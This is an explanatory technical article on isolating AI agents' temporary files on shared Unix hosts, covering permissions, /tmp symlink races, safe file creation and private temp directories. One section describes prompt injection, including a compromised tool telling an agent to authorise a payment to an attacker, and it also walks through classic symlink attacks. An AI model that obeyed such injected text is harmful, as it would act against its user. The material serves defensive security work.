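# Per-session file access for AI agents on a shared computer, and its limits

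## Users, agents and files on a shared computer

Per-session file access is a way of running AI agents in which the operating system lets each run read and write only the directories its task needs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an AI agent as a large language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can use a command line, and the commands they run (compilers, test suites, throwaway scripts) need somewhere to put temporary files. On Linux and other systems descended from Unix, that place is usually /tmp, a single directory in which every user of the machine may create files. An agent with access to all of /tmp therefore works in the same directory as the machine's other users and their agents.

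Unix was developed on machines that many people used at once, and its protections keep different users' files apart reasonably well. They do far less to separate two programs run by the same user. This problem is much older than agents, but agents have made it common, because one developer may now run several at the same time, each on a different job and with the developer's full rights.

Suppose Alice and Bob have accounts on the same host, meaning one computer with one running operating system, such as a laboratory server. A session is one run of an agent on a task, from start to exit, including every command the agent launches. Alice has two sessions running, A1 and A2. A1 is repairing a failing test in her billing program, and A2 is reading web pages and summarising them for her. Bob also has two sessions running, B1 and B2.

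### User IDs and permission bits

The operating system identifies Alice by a number, her user ID or UID. Say hers is 1001 and Bob's is 1002. Every process (a running program) has a UID, and every file has its owner's UID and the number of a group of users. When a process opens a file, the kernel, the core of the operating system, compares the two UIDs and then checks the file's permission bits.

There are nine of these bits, in three groups of three. According to the Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)*, the kernel uses the first group if the process has the owner's UID, the second if the process belongs to the file's group, and the third otherwise. Within each group, one bit permits reading, one writing and one executing. People write each group as an octal digit, adding 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute. Mode 0644 lets the owner read and write and everyone else only read, while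 mode 0600 lets only the owner read and write. The administrator's account, root, traditionally bypasses these checks.

On a directory, the execute bit grants search permission, which allows a process to pass through the directory to reach something inside it. The kernel resolves a path such as /home/alice/billing/test.log one component at a time and requires search permission on each directory along the way. If /home/alice has mode 0700, Bob cannot reach anything beneath it, even a file whose own mode is 0644. Private temporary directories rely heavily on this rule.

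A directory is in effect a list of names, and anyone with write permission on it can change the list. Deleting a file means removing its name, so the right to delete depends on the directory and not on the file's own permission bits. The manual page *unlink(2)*, which covers the system call that deletes files, lists a permission error for a process that lacks write access to the containing directory or search permission on a directory in the path. If Alice puts a file with mode 0600 into a directory with mode 0777, Bob cannot read the file, but he can delete it and put one of his own in its place under the same name.

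Most people never choose a mode for their files. A program that creates a file passes a mode to the kernel, commonly 0666, and the kernel removes any permissions set in the process's umask. The typical umask, 022, turns 0666 into 0644 (*umask(2)*). A umask of 077 turns it into 0600, and the explanation of a security-checklist rule, STIG Viewer's *RHEL 9 must define default permissions for the system default profile* (2026), uses that value. Red Hat's *Managing file system permissions* lists a default of 0022 for both ordinary users and root on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, but Red Hat's guide for version 8 lists 0002 for ordinary users, which leaves new files writable by the whole group.

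The umask can only remove permissions, so a program that creates a file with mode 0600 never gets broader permissions than that. A program that doesn't restrict the mode itself gets whatever the umask allows. A child process inherits its parent's umask, so the value in Alice's shell when she starts an agent applies to every command the agent runs, unless something changes it along the way. With the common umask of 022, Bob can read the log that A1's test run writes to /tmp.

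### /tmp, symbolic links and TMPDIR

The Filesystem Hierarchy Standard, the convention for where Linux systems keep files, requires a system to provide */tmp* for programs that need temporary files, so every user must be able to write to it. Programs must not assume that anything there survives from one invocation to the next. With plain mode 0777, every user could also delete other users' files in the directory.

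An additional permission bit, the sticky bit, solves this problem. According to NetBSD's *sticky(7)*, only a file's owner, the directory's owner or the superuser may remove or rename a file in a sticky directory. Oracle's *Sticky Bit* lists /tmp as drwxrwxrwt, where the final t marks the sticky bit. In octal, this is mode 1777. A directory such as /tmp, where every user of the host may create files, is called a shared temporary directory.

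The sticky bit only restricts who can delete or rename files in /tmp. Bob can still list the names of the files A1 has been writing, and each file's mode still determines who can read it. Bob can also create a name in /tmp before Alice's program does, which attackers have used in races, where a file changes between a program's check of it and its use of it. The sticky bit doesn't separate A1 from A2 either, because the kernel checks whether the process has the file owner's UID, and both sessions run as 1001.

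Symbolic links make shared directories even riskier. A symbolic link, or symlink, is a small file that redirects any program that opens it to another path. The kernel follows symlinks automatically (Linux allows up to 40 while resolving a single path) and checks permissions on the destination using the UID of the process that opened the link, so the person who created the link needs no rights over the destination. If Bob leaves a link in /tmp that points to a file in Alice's home directory, and one of Alice's programs writes to the link's path, then on a system without later protections the program changes Alice's file using her permissions.

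Programs can put temporary files somewhere other than /tmp. An environment variable is a named string that a process passes to the processes it starts, and by convention the variable TMPDIR holds the path of the directory to use for temporary files. POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, now makes this convention formal for the `sort` utility. *sort ENVIRONMENT VARIABLES list is missing TMPDIR*, a ticket from the Austin Group, which maintains the standard, contains text for Issue 8 that gives TMPDIR precedence over the default directory.

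Elsewhere it depends on the program. Gwyn (1989), answering a question on the Usenet group comp.unix.questions, pointed out that TMPDIR affects only programs that check it, and that some have the name of their temporary directory hard-wired. This limitation is inherent, because programs can ignore environment variables. If Alice's agent software sets TMPDIR to a fresh directory, most well-behaved tools will use that directory, but a tool with /tmp written into its code will keep using /tmp, or fail if it can't.

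### What a harness starts

A language model produces text, and a program called the harness surrounds the model and carries out the tool calls in that text. Pirch and colleagues, who call this program the "runtime", describe it as running in a loop. The harness assembles a list of messages from its standing instructions and the user's request, and passes the list to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness parses it, runs the tool, appends the result to the list and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on the number of steps.

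When Alice starts the harness from her command line, its process carries her UID, 1001. If the model asks to run the billing program's tests, the harness starts a shell, the shell starts the test runner, and the test runner starts a dozen other programs. Each process inherits UID 1001 from its parent. The kernel checks the permissions of these processes, not of the model. Because the processes belong to Alice, they may open any file she may open, including her source code, her saved passwords, her login keys for other machines and the files of her other sessions. Permission bits cannot express a rule that applies to Alice's agent but not to Alice.

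Some harnesses also start subagents. A subagent is another model loop, with its own list of messages, that does part of the job. Its commands run under the same UID as everything else, and it counts as part of the session that launched it.

A harness can inspect a tool call and refuse it if the path looks wrong. That works for a tool that only reads one file. It works badly for a shell command, because a command that builds a program may open thousands of files that its text doesn't name. Where the check runs also matters. In a case study of four agents, including the popular personal assistant OpenClaw, Pirch and colleagues found that all four enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input, so no stronger control backed up the check. They excluded coding agents, which they considered to have more tightly controlled environments, so the result doesn't transfer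 to those directly. But it shows why people want a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on a process and everything it starts.

### Least privilege, and why agents strain it

An agent with all of its user's rights breaks the principle of least privilege, one of eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975). It requires every program and every user to operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The principle's main benefit, according to the paper, is that it limits the damage from an accident or an error.

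Two other ideas from Saltzer and Schroeder apply here. The first is the principal, the entity to which a system grants authorizations and which it therefore holds accountable. On Unix the principal is in practice the UID, so A1 and A2 are a single principal. Saltzer and Schroeder compared information under uniform protection to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with the combination can take any of them. Similarly, each of Alice's sessions can access everything that belongs to her. The second idea is least common mechanism, the advice to minimise whatever several users share and depend on, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information between them. On Unix, /tmp is an especially clear example of a shared mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder regarded a violation of their design principles as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design, since they didn't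 consider the principles absolute.

It is hard to work out how much an agent's access can be reduced. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) contrasts agents with Android apps. An app has a fixed purpose, its developer picks permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent's task comes as a request in ordinary language, with no such code to read in advance.

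Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, to say that the work is done. The policy should let the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but touch nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Then the user asks for a summary of the same issue, and the policy has to change. By now the agent's context (the text the model works from) may hold material from the page that an outsider wrote. Erasing the context and deriving a new policy is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned. Keeping the context means granting new rights while untrusted text is present. The researchers leave this as an open problem.

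Access is harder to limit for shell commands than for a single comment box. To repair its failing test, A1 might need to read a configuration file in another project, install a missing library or start a database. Nobody can list those steps beforehand, because A1 chooses each command after seeing the output of the last. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that hand-written access rules quickly become inadequate when plans change with new facts. Asking Alice to approve every new path is not a good solution either, because, as the paper also observes, people tend to avoid or switch off security measures that burden them too much. The paper proposes creating a short-lived agent for each task, giving it only the data the task needs and discarding it afterwards, but it presents this as a conceptual framework and concentrates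 on personal data, not files.

Temporary files are the easiest part of this problem. Nobody knows in advance which ones A1 will write, but their location usually doesn't matter, so the harness can choose it before the first command runs. It can create an empty directory for the session, point TMPDIR at it, and replace the access to /tmp with a path grant for that directory alone. (A path grant is a rule that lets a process read or write under a named directory.) This works less well for tools that hard-code /tmp and for files that two sessions need to share.

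### Neighbours, accidents and attacks

A1 shares the host with other users and processes. Bob types commands under UID 1002, and the kernel applies the same permission checks to his sessions, B1 and B2, as to Bob himself. Alice's other session, A2, has the same UID as A1. A1's own subagents share both its UID and its task. System services, the background programs that come with the machine, run either as root or under their own UIDs. On many systems, one of these services deletes old files from /tmp.

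An agent can damage another agent's work by accident. Suppose A1 writes its test results to /tmp/results.txt, a name many scripts would use, and B1 then tries to write to the same file. If Alice owns the file and its mode is 0644, B1 gets an error. If A2 tries instead, the write succeeds because A2 also runs as Alice. A1 may then read A2's text and report it as the test results, with no error to reveal the mistake. Similarly, if one of Alice's agents empties /tmp to free disk space, the sticky bit protects Bob's files, but the agent deletes the files of every session Alice has open.

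An attack is deliberate. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification and unauthorised denial of use, and noted that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user of the system. On this host, Bob would be such an intruder if he turned hostile. When agents run on the machine, an attacker does not need an account, because the text an agent reads can influence what it does.

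Prompt injection is possible because the model receives Alice's request, its standing instructions and the contents of whatever it has opened as one stream of text, and may act on an instruction anywhere in it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a trip to Paris, and a compromised flight-search tool returns results with a note telling the agent to authorise a 500-dollar payment to the attacker. Filtering out such notes is difficult because agents are supposed to follow some instructions they find while working, such as those in a tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful adjustment from harmful injection by where the text came from and how far it changes the task, but they add that the source of an agent's instructions is hard to establish. They also warn against relying on the model to guard itself. If a guard refuses correctly 99% of the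 time, an attacker can look for the other 1%, whereas a limit enforced by the operating system applies whatever the model has read.

This makes it harder for Alice to separate trusted agents from hostile ones. A2 mostly reads web pages written by strangers. If a page contains an injected instruction and A2 follows it, the resulting commands run under UID 1001 and can read, change or delete A1's files in /tmp. Files in /tmp can also carry injections. If B1 leaves a file there and A1 opens it while looking for its own output, any instructions in the file enter A1's context.

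## The shared /tmp directory and its races, 1970s to 2018

Early Unix programs wrote temporary files because they had little memory. On the PDP-11, the minicomputer on which Unix developed in the 1970s, a program could address at most 64 kilobytes of data at a time. Editors kept the text being edited in a disk file, and the C compiler ran as a series of separate programs, each of which left a file for the next. These files couldn't always go in the current directory, because it might belong to another user. Putting them in /tmp, a directory open to everyone, solved this, and the administrator could place it on whichever disk had room and empty it when the machine restarted.

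For years /tmp was an ordinary directory with mode 0777. 4.3BSD, Berkeley's 1986 version of Unix, gave the sticky bit its present meaning for directories. (The name comes from the bit's earlier use on program files, where it told the kernel to keep a program's code in swap space after the program exited.) With the bit set on /tmp, Bob could no longer delete or rename Alice's files there. He could still take any unused name, and delete and replace his own files. Most attacks in /tmp use one of these two abilities.

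### A write that lands somewhere else

Suppose that every night one of Alice's programs checks that the name /tmp/report.txt is free, then saves a report there. Bob knows the name because he has seen the file before.

1. Alice's program asks the kernel whether /tmp/report.txt exists. It doesn't.
2. Bob creates a symlink called /tmp/report.txt that points to /home/alice/.profile, the file of commands that Alice's shell runs when she logs in.
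3. Alice's program opens /tmp/report.txt for writing. The kernel follows the link and opens .profile.
4. The program writes its report over Alice's login commands.

Setting Alice's home directory to mode 0700 keeps Bob out but doesn't stop the attack, because Alice's own process opens .profile. In the mild case, she loses a file. If Bob can influence the text of the report, he can choose commands that will run as Alice the next time she logs in. When the victim is a program that runs as root, the link can point to any file on the machine.

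Bob has to act between steps 1 and 3, which may leave him very little time, but he can try again every night. If the program makes no check, he can plant the link hours ahead. Ordinary shell commands make no such check. The Linux kernel documentation on path lookup has a two-line example in which /tmp/foo is a link to the name "bar" and a user then redirects the output of `echo` to /tmp/foo. The shell creates a file called /tmp/bar, so the link's target doesn't have to exist beforehand.

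### Names and descriptors

Security researchers call the general flaw "time of check to time of use", and they knew of it long before anyone studied it systematically in Unix programs. Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, trace it to two reports on operating-system security from 1976 and 1978. Their main example is a setuid program, which runs with the rights of the file's owner (here root) no matter who starts it. The program must not let users write to files they couldn't write to unaided, so it first checks with the kernel whether the user may write to /tmp/X and then opens /tmp/X as root. Between these two steps, the user deletes /tmp/X and replaces it with a hard link to /etc/passwd, the system's list of accounts. (A hard link is a second name for an existing file.) The program then opens the account list for writing. Several versions of the terminal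 program xterm had this flaw in the code that logged a session to a file. The sticky bit would not have prevented the deletion, since the attacker owned the original /tmp/X.

Bishop and Dilger argue that such an attack needs two conditions. The programming condition is that the program makes two system calls on the same object, and the second relies on the result of the first. The environmental condition is that, between the two calls, an untrusted user can change which object the name refers to.

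The programming condition depends on how the program refers to the file. The operating system looks up a path name again at every call, one directory after another, so two calls that use the same path name may reach different files. A file descriptor, the number a process receives when it opens a file, keeps referring to that file even if the name is removed or comes to point to another file. A program that opens the file once and then does all its checking and writing through the descriptor therefore works on the same file throughout.

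For the environmental condition, the researchers proved a simple rule about paths. Write w(x) for "an untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval". Then

w(d1/d2/…/dn/f) = w(d1) or w(d2) or … or w(dn) or w(f).

Their test checks each component of a path in turn, and the path is safe only if every component passes. A trusted user must own the component, it must not be world-writable, and if its group can write to it, every member of the group must be trusted too. They make an exception for a world-writable directory with the sticky bit set, provided that the next component already exists, because then only that component's owner can remove it.

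They also wrote a script that searched source code for the programming condition, and ran it on version 8.6.10 of sendmail, a mail server with a long record of security holes. The script reported 24 suspicious pairs of calls, and a manual check ruled out all but 5. The script could also miss real flaws, because it recognised two calls as referring to the same file only if the code wrote the file name identically in both.

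One of the five was serious, though. When sendmail appended a message to a file, it looked up the file's permission mode at the start and restored it at the end, both times by name. An attacker who replaced the file with a link between those steps could use sendmail to make the file of hashed passwords, which normally only root can read, readable by every user. Sendmail 8.7 fixed this by changing the mode through the file descriptor.

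No tool can find all such flaws and report only real ones. Bishop and Dilger point out that this follows from Rice's theorem, under which no procedure can decide a non-trivial property of behaviour for every program. A checker must also know the permissions on the machine where the program will run, and the source code does not contain them.

### Harms that need no race

A temporary file can leak information even when no link is involved. Other users can often read it, and even if its mode is 0600, they can see its name, size, owner and the time of its last change. They could guess from a name like acme-merger-draft.txt that Acme is planning a merger.

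Bob can also take a name before Alice's program does, which is called squatting. Suppose he creates /tmp/report.txt as an ordinary file with mode 0666, and Alice's program then opens that name with a call that creates the file if it doesn't exist. Because the file already exists, the kernel opens it and ignores both the mode the program requested and Alice's umask, which apply only to new files. Alice's report is now in a file that Bob owns. Temple University's course slides on file system security describe this as a loss of both integrity and confidentiality, because the attacker controls the contents and can read them. The slides advise students to avoid publicly writable directories where they can and to treat any file found in one as untrusted.

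Directories in /tmp are a worse problem than files. Scripts often run `mkdir -p /tmp/build`, which succeeds even if another user has already created the directory. If Bob created it and made it writable by everyone, Alice's files go into a directory he owns. The sticky bit on /tmp does not protect files inside that directory, so Bob can delete hers or replace them with symlinks. If he sets the directory's mode to 0700 instead, her script fails.

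These attacks all depend on Bob knowing or guessing the file's name. The names that language models make up for throwaway scripts, such as /tmp/test.py, are among the easiest to guess.

### Creating a file safely

The basic remedy is to check for a file and create it in a single step. A program can open the file with the flag O_CREAT, which creates it if it is missing, together with O_EXCL, which makes the call fail if the name already exists. The kernel does the check and the creation in one operation, so Bob cannot act between them. A symlink counts as an existing name, even if it points to nothing. Slides from UC Riverside recommend this pair of flags against squatting, and O_NOFOLLOW for programs that open existing files and should refuse symlinks.

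O_NOFOLLOW applies only to the last component of a path. In *Securing Path Resolution*, a talk for Linux developers, SUSE developer Aleksa Sarai explains that if a program opens /foo/bar/shadow, the flag covers a symlink at "shadow" but not one at "bar". Checking "bar" first brings back the race, because an attacker may replace it during the lookup. Sarai's answer was a new system call, openat2, with flags that restrict the whole lookup. One rejects every symlink in the path, and another rejects any path that leads outside a given starting directory.

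A program that gets an error from exclusive creation needs another name to try, preferably one that nobody can predict. The C library function mktemp returned a name that was unused at the time but left the program to open the file later, which is the check-then-use flaw again. According to the encyclopedia article *Time-of-check to time-of-use*, the mail program of 4.3BSD had an exploitable race for that reason in the early 1990s. The names were also easy to guess, because implementations that followed 4.3BSD built them from the process's number and a single letter, which left 26 possibilities.

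Its replacement, mkstemp, chooses the name, creates the file exclusively with mode 0600 and returns an open descriptor, so the program never has to look the name up again. If the name exists, mkstemp tries another. The caller supplies a pattern that ends in six X's, and the usual Linux version replaces each X with one of 62 characters (upper- and lowercase letters and digits), which gives about 56.8 billion possible names. Bob would have to create about 28 billion files to make half of mkstemp's attempts fail.

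The randomness protects against squatting and a flood of failures. Exclusive creation stops the symlink attack, even if Bob guesses the name correctly, because mkstemp would get an error when it tried to create the file and would try another name. The related function mkdtemp makes a directory with mode 0700 in the same way. A program can use any file names inside that directory, since other ordinary users can't see or create files there. Shell scripts can get the same results from the command `mktemp`, which, unlike the C function of the same name, creates the file or directory at once.

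Linux 3.11, released in 2013, added O_TMPFILE, a flag that creates a file with no name. Nobody can claim the file's name first, and the file doesn't show up when Bob lists the directory. The kernel discards it when the last process closes it, so it suits a program's scratch data. It is less useful to a compiler that has to tell the next program which file to read, though the compiler can give the file a name later. Not every filesystem supports the flag.

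### Who else can change the path

In 2010 programmers were still making old mistakes with temporary files, although good functions for handling them had existed for many years. Chari, Halevi and Venema (2010), in *Where Do You Want to Go Today?*, counted at least 177 entries in the US National Vulnerability Database since the start of 2008 for flaws that let an attacker use symlinks to create, delete or alter files. They concluded that it was unrealistic to expect every application to include its own defenses, and designed a test that a system library or the kernel could apply on behalf of all applications.

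The test depends on who can influence where a path leads. Chari and colleagues call a user a manipulator of a path if the lookup passes through any directory that the user owns or may write to. The path /etc/passwd has one manipulator, root. A mailbox at /home/joe/mbox has two, root and Joe. Even if root owns /tmp/amanda, every user on the machine is a manipulator of /tmp/amanda/foo, because everyone can write to /tmp. A path is safe for a user if it has no manipulators other than root and that user.

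Chari and colleagues are stricter here than Bishop and Dilger, who accepted a sticky directory as long as the next component of the path exists. They object that the sticky bit stops Bob from removing other people's files from /tmp but not from moving other people's files into it. If he can write to another directory where Alice keeps a file, he can rename that file into /tmp under any name he chooses. The file still belongs to Alice, so a program that checks only the owner would accept it.

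Their procedure, safe-open, resolves a path one component at a time, starting in a safe mode. It switches to an unsafe mode when it reaches a directory that the group or the world can write to, or that belongs to someone other than root or the caller. From then on it refuses to follow symlinks or "..", or to open a file that has more than one hard link. If a file has a safe name for a user, safe-open is guaranteed never to open it for that user through an unsafe name. In the example of Alice's report, /home/alice/.profile is a safe name for her, so no link in /tmp can make her program open that file.

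The researchers put this procedure in a library between the programs and the operating system, and ran it on fresh installations of Fedora, Ubuntu and FreeBSD. Very few programs did anything that the policy would forbid. According to the paper, the procedure would also have blocked all 177 recorded flaws. This is good evidence, but the library only logged violations and let the operations go ahead, so it was not quite a trial in use. The only serious problem was on the one production machine they examined, where the strict policy would have broken a website that several people ran together using group-writable directories and many symlinks. For such cases they describe a looser variant, which follows a link out of an unsafe directory unless the file at the end also has a safe name.

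### The rules in the Linux kernel

Linux adopted something much narrower. The commit message of the Linux kernel's *fs: add link restrictions* lists proposals from 1996, 1997, 2005 and 2010, along with the objections that had blocked them. Some developers said the change belonged in the core filesystem code and others said it belonged in a separate security module, and the message gives each objection as the reply to the other. Another objection was that programs should just use mkstemp or exclusive creation. The reply was that "new software is written all the time that makes these mistakes". The patch, by Kees Cook (2012), entered the kernel source on 29 July of that year and was first released in Linux 3.6.

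With the setting protected_symlinks at 1, the kernel refuses to follow a symlink when all of these hold:

- the directory that contains the link is both sticky and world-writable
- the user who is following the link does not own it
- the owner of the link is not the owner of the directory.

Because /tmp belongs to root, this rule lets Alice follow her own links and root's there, but not Bob's. Step 3 of the attack on her report now fails with a "permission denied" error. Root gets the same error on Bob's link. The code deliberately ignores root's usual privilege to bypass permission checks, because attackers most want to trick programs running as root.

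A second setting, protected_hardlinks, lets users create hard links only to files they own, or to regular files that they can both read and write and that aren't set to run with their owner's or group's rights. Root is exempt. Ubuntu's *File handling* explains why the rule must apply in every directory. If /etc and /home are on the same disk partition, an ordinary user could otherwise create a hard link in a home directory to /etc/shadow, the file of hashed passwords, and hope that some privileged program would treat it as one of the user's own files. A hard link could also keep an old, vulnerable setuid program on the disk after the administrator had upgraded it.

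Cook's message had said nobody had yet found an application that relied on the old behaviour of symlinks. But the rules did break things, so on 26 October 2012 Linus Torvalds (2012), who leads the kernel project, switched both settings off by default. "We do not cause regressions that people notice in the kernel", he wrote, and he left the choice to the distributions. Hutchings (2012), in *fs*, switched them back on by default for Debian with a patch dated 2 November, and Gentoo has carried the same patch. Most people on a mainstream distribution therefore get the protection from the distribution rather than from the kernel's own defaults.

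Neither rule stops Bob from creating an ordinary file under a name that another user's program is about to use. *namei* (Mesoraca, 2018), a commit dated 23 August 2018 and first released in Linux 4.19, partly fixed this. It added the settings protected_regular, for ordinary files, and protected_fifos, for FIFOs, which are named channels that pass data from one process to another. At value 1, a process gets an error when it uses O_CREAT to open an existing file of the kind covered, if the file is in a sticky, world-writable directory and belongs to neither the process's user nor the directory's owner. Value 2 extends this to sticky directories that only a group can write to. Mesoraca listed eight flaws, reported between 2000 and 2016, that the rule would have prevented. He warned that the list was incomplete because reports often left out this method of attack.

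The rule applies only when a program opens a file with O_CREAT, the flag it passes when it expects to create the file. If Bob leaves a file called /tmp/results.txt and one of Alice's agents reads it without that flag, the kernel allows it. The agent then mistakes Bob's text for its own results, or for instructions.

This rule also applies to root, which surprises people. Folkesson's *Protected FIFOs and regular files* describes how root may be unable to open another user's file in /tmp. He also writes that the protection has been on by default since 4.19, but the kernel source that Hutchings's patch modifies gives the two variables no starting value, which in C means zero, or off. Administrators can check the actual settings in /proc/sys/fs.

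### Subdirectories and shared UIDs

The symlink rule checks only the directory that contains the link. In a bug report, Debian's *linux* (2023), a user complained that a link in a directory with mode 1777 stopped working when the directory no longer belonged to root, and called this "obviously insane". This probably happened because root had made the link, so the change of ownership took away the third exemption. The user had also noticed that an identical link worked in a new subdirectory of the same sticky directory. The rule allows this because the subdirectory was not itself sticky and world-writable. For the same reason, a link in /tmp/build, if Bob can write there, gets none of the protection that a link in /tmp gets.

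Another gap is that the Linux kernel applies the check only to the final component of a path, not to links in the middle. If Bob makes /tmp/build a link to one of Alice's directories, and her program writes to /tmp/build/results.txt, the kernel follows his link without the check. Chari and colleagues warned of this in 2010, giving the example of an attacker who makes /tmp/amanda a link to /etc. A Linux program must explicitly request a check of the whole path, for instance through openat2. Flaws of this kind still appear in new software. CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, lists one from September 2026 in the agent program NanoClaw.

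All of these rules compare user IDs. If A2 follows an injected instruction and plants a symlink in /tmp, the kernel lets A1 follow it because both the link and A1 have UID 1001. The rules for hard links, FIFOs and regular files make the same exception for matching UIDs, and the sticky bit lets A2 delete A1's files. Exclusive creation still protects A1 from any link planted beforehand, including A2's. But once the file exists, A2 can open, rewrite or replace it, and a random name doesn't prevent this if A2 can list the directory. Chari and colleagues left such cases out of their design because they considered protection between processes with the same UID "virtually impossible in most POSIX systems".

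## Private temporary directories for users and services

The defences described so far try to make a shared temporary directory safer. An operating system can instead give each user, login or service its own. One way is to create a directory with mode 0700 at another path and tell programs to use it, but this doesn't help with programs that hard-code /tmp. The other way is a mount namespace, a Linux feature that gives a process and everything it starts their own view of the directory tree, so that /tmp can lead to a different directory for different programs. This works even for programs that hard-code /tmp, but it also cuts them off from anything that other programs leave in the real /tmp.

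### A /tmp for each login

Linux administrators have been able to set up private /tmp directories for logins since the mid-2000s, using pam_namespace. This is a module for PAM (Pluggable Authentication Modules), the library that login programs call to check a password and prepare the user's session. The administrator lists the directories to divide and picks a method for each. Suppose the method for /tmp is "user" and the private copies go in /tmp-inst. When Alice logs in, the module does three things:

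1. It moves her login into a new mount namespace.
2. It creates /tmp-inst/alice, unless that directory already exists.
3. It bind mounts the directory over /tmp, which means that its contents now appear at /tmp for every program in her login.

Bob's login gets /tmp-inst/bob as its /tmp, so a link he plants there never appears in another user's /tmp. According to Linux-PAM's *namespace.conf(5)*, /tmp-inst must have mode 0000 by default. This stops ordinary users from reaching each other's private directories through the real path.

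The "user" method gives each user a separate directory, which all of that user's logins share. If Alice logs in twice, she gets two namespaces with the same /tmp-inst/alice mounted in both. On systems that run SELinux, an access-control system, the "level" and "context" methods also divide the directory by security label. Only "tmpdir" and "tmpfs" give two logins of one user different contents. "tmpdir" makes a new directory for each login, and "tmpfs" mounts a new in-memory filesystem. The module deletes a "tmpdir" directory when the login closes, but a "user" directory stays until someone deletes it.

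An administrator has to add pam_namespace separately to each login route, such as the console or remote access, and may exempt some users. Programs started through a route without it use the ordinary /tmp, so two of Alice's programs may look for each other's files in different directories. The module also keeps later changes to the host's mounts from reaching the login session. If the administrator attaches a disk after Alice has logged in, she doesn't see it unless the administrator has configured such changes to reach her session.

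Private directories can still put root at risk. The module can run a setup script as root each time it prepares a directory, and Linux-PAM's *pam_namespace* (2026) advises caution because an unprivileged user controls that directory.

### The per-user directory on macOS

Apple used permissions to keep each user's temporary files private. On Mac OS X Tiger, released in 2005, the user with UID 501 had temporary files under /private/var/tmp/folders.501, according to a programmer's question in *Re: temporary files and subsequent cleanup*, a message on an Apple mailing list. Anyone could predict that name, and /var/tmp, like /tmp, is open to every user. By Leopard, released in 2007, the files had moved to /var/folders.

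Ordinary users can't create directories there. According to Apple's *dirhelper(8)* (2006), a privileged helper creates them on demand, so Bob can't take Alice's directory name before she needs it. The helper computes the name from the user's UID and a longer account identifier, so Alice's programs find the same path every time. Apple's *_dirhelper.c* gives the temporary directory mode 0700, so Bob's programs can't enter it. In Chari and colleagues' terms, the path's only manipulators are root and Alice.

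Programs get the path from TMPDIR or by asking the system. Apple's manual page *confstr(3)* describes a parent directory with mode 0755 and warns against putting sensitive files there because other users can see them. Apple kept /tmp, so programs that hard-code it still share a directory with every user on the machine.

The same helper also deletes old files. In *Can dirhelper delete files in NSTemporaryDirectory() while app is running?*, another message on an Apple list, a developer read Leopard's configuration and found that the helper ran at startup and every day at 3:35 a.m., removing files more than three days old. The manual page for macOS 15.2 still gives three days without access as the default, so a program left running can lose a temporary file it has not accessed for that long.

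The location also causes errors in programs that compare paths as text. On macOS, /var is a symlink to /private/var, so the same directory has two paths. *macOS's Weird Temporary Directory* (jahed.dev, 2021) describes a test that made a directory and compared an expected path with the one its program returned. The paths matched on Linux and Windows but not on macOS. A path grant can fail for the same reason if the rule contains one path and the kernel checks the other.

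### XDG_RUNTIME_DIR

Desktop programs on Linux had a related problem with sockets, the endpoints through which running programs talk to each other. Many sockets are files, and programs usually put them in /tmp. On 6 November 2010, Poettering (2010), in *[RFC] XDG_RUNTIME_DIR*, proposed a directory for such files that would belong to one user and last only while that user was logged in. He had worked it out with Ryan Lortie, who had made a similar proposal earlier.

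The draft let only the user write to the directory. David Zeuthen objected that others might still read it or list its contents, and asked for mode 0700. Poettering agreed three days after the proposal, citing file locks in particular. On Unix, a process that can open a file for reading can usually lock it, so Bob could have stalled one of Alice's programs by locking a file he could only read.

The current *XDG Base Directory Specification* (Bastian, Karlitskaya and colleagues, 2021) requires the directory to belong to the user, have mode 0700 and be on a local filesystem. It must be created at the user's first login and removed at the last logout. If the user logs in more than once, every login must get the same directory.

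On most Linux distributions, systemd, the software that starts and supervises services, creates this directory at /run/user/ followed by the UID. If Alice has two logins at the same time, both see the same contents, according to systemd's manual. For private data, the manual recommends putting the login's number, which programs can read from the variable XDG_SESSION_ID, in the file name. This prevents accidental clashes between logins but doesn't stop one login's programs from accessing the other's files.

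The directory named by XDG_RUNTIME_DIR also cannot replace /tmp. It may be in memory, so the specification tells programs not to put larger files there, and a test run that writes gigabytes must use another location. The specification also permits periodic cleaning of files whose access time is more than six hours old. Alpine Linux's *XDG RUNTIME DIR* lists Wayland, which handles windows on many Linux desktops, and the sound system PipeWire among the software that depends on the variable, but systemd leaves it unset when a user switches to another account within a login. A job that Alice leaves running after her last logout may lose its directory.

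### PrivateTmp for services

Background services were a worse risk than desktop programs because many ran as root. Fedora's developers wanted to give them private temporary directories because new entries for programs that used /tmp insecurely seemed to appear every week in the CVE list, the public catalogue of security flaws (Fedora Project, 2012).

The tool was PrivateTmp, a systemd setting that Fedora 16 already had. According to Red Hat (2014), systemd allocates a directory, creates a mount namespace, bind mounts the directory inside it and then starts the service, which sees an ordinary, empty /tmp. It does the same for /var/tmp, which holds temporary files that should survive a restart. Early versions had bugs, but by Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7 the web server Apache and the printing service cups used the setting by default. Red Hat advised services to avoid /tmp altogether, and to use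 PrivateTmp only if they needed /tmp and didn't need to communicate with other users through it.

The setting is still off unless a service's configuration turns it on. Once it is on, according to systemd's manual, no outside process can exchange files with the service through /tmp. In *systemd private tmp dirs*, a thread on the CentOS mailing list, an administrator couldn't understand why a service failed to find a file that was plainly there. Two services can share one private /tmp if the administrator joins their namespaces with the JoinsNamespaceOf setting.

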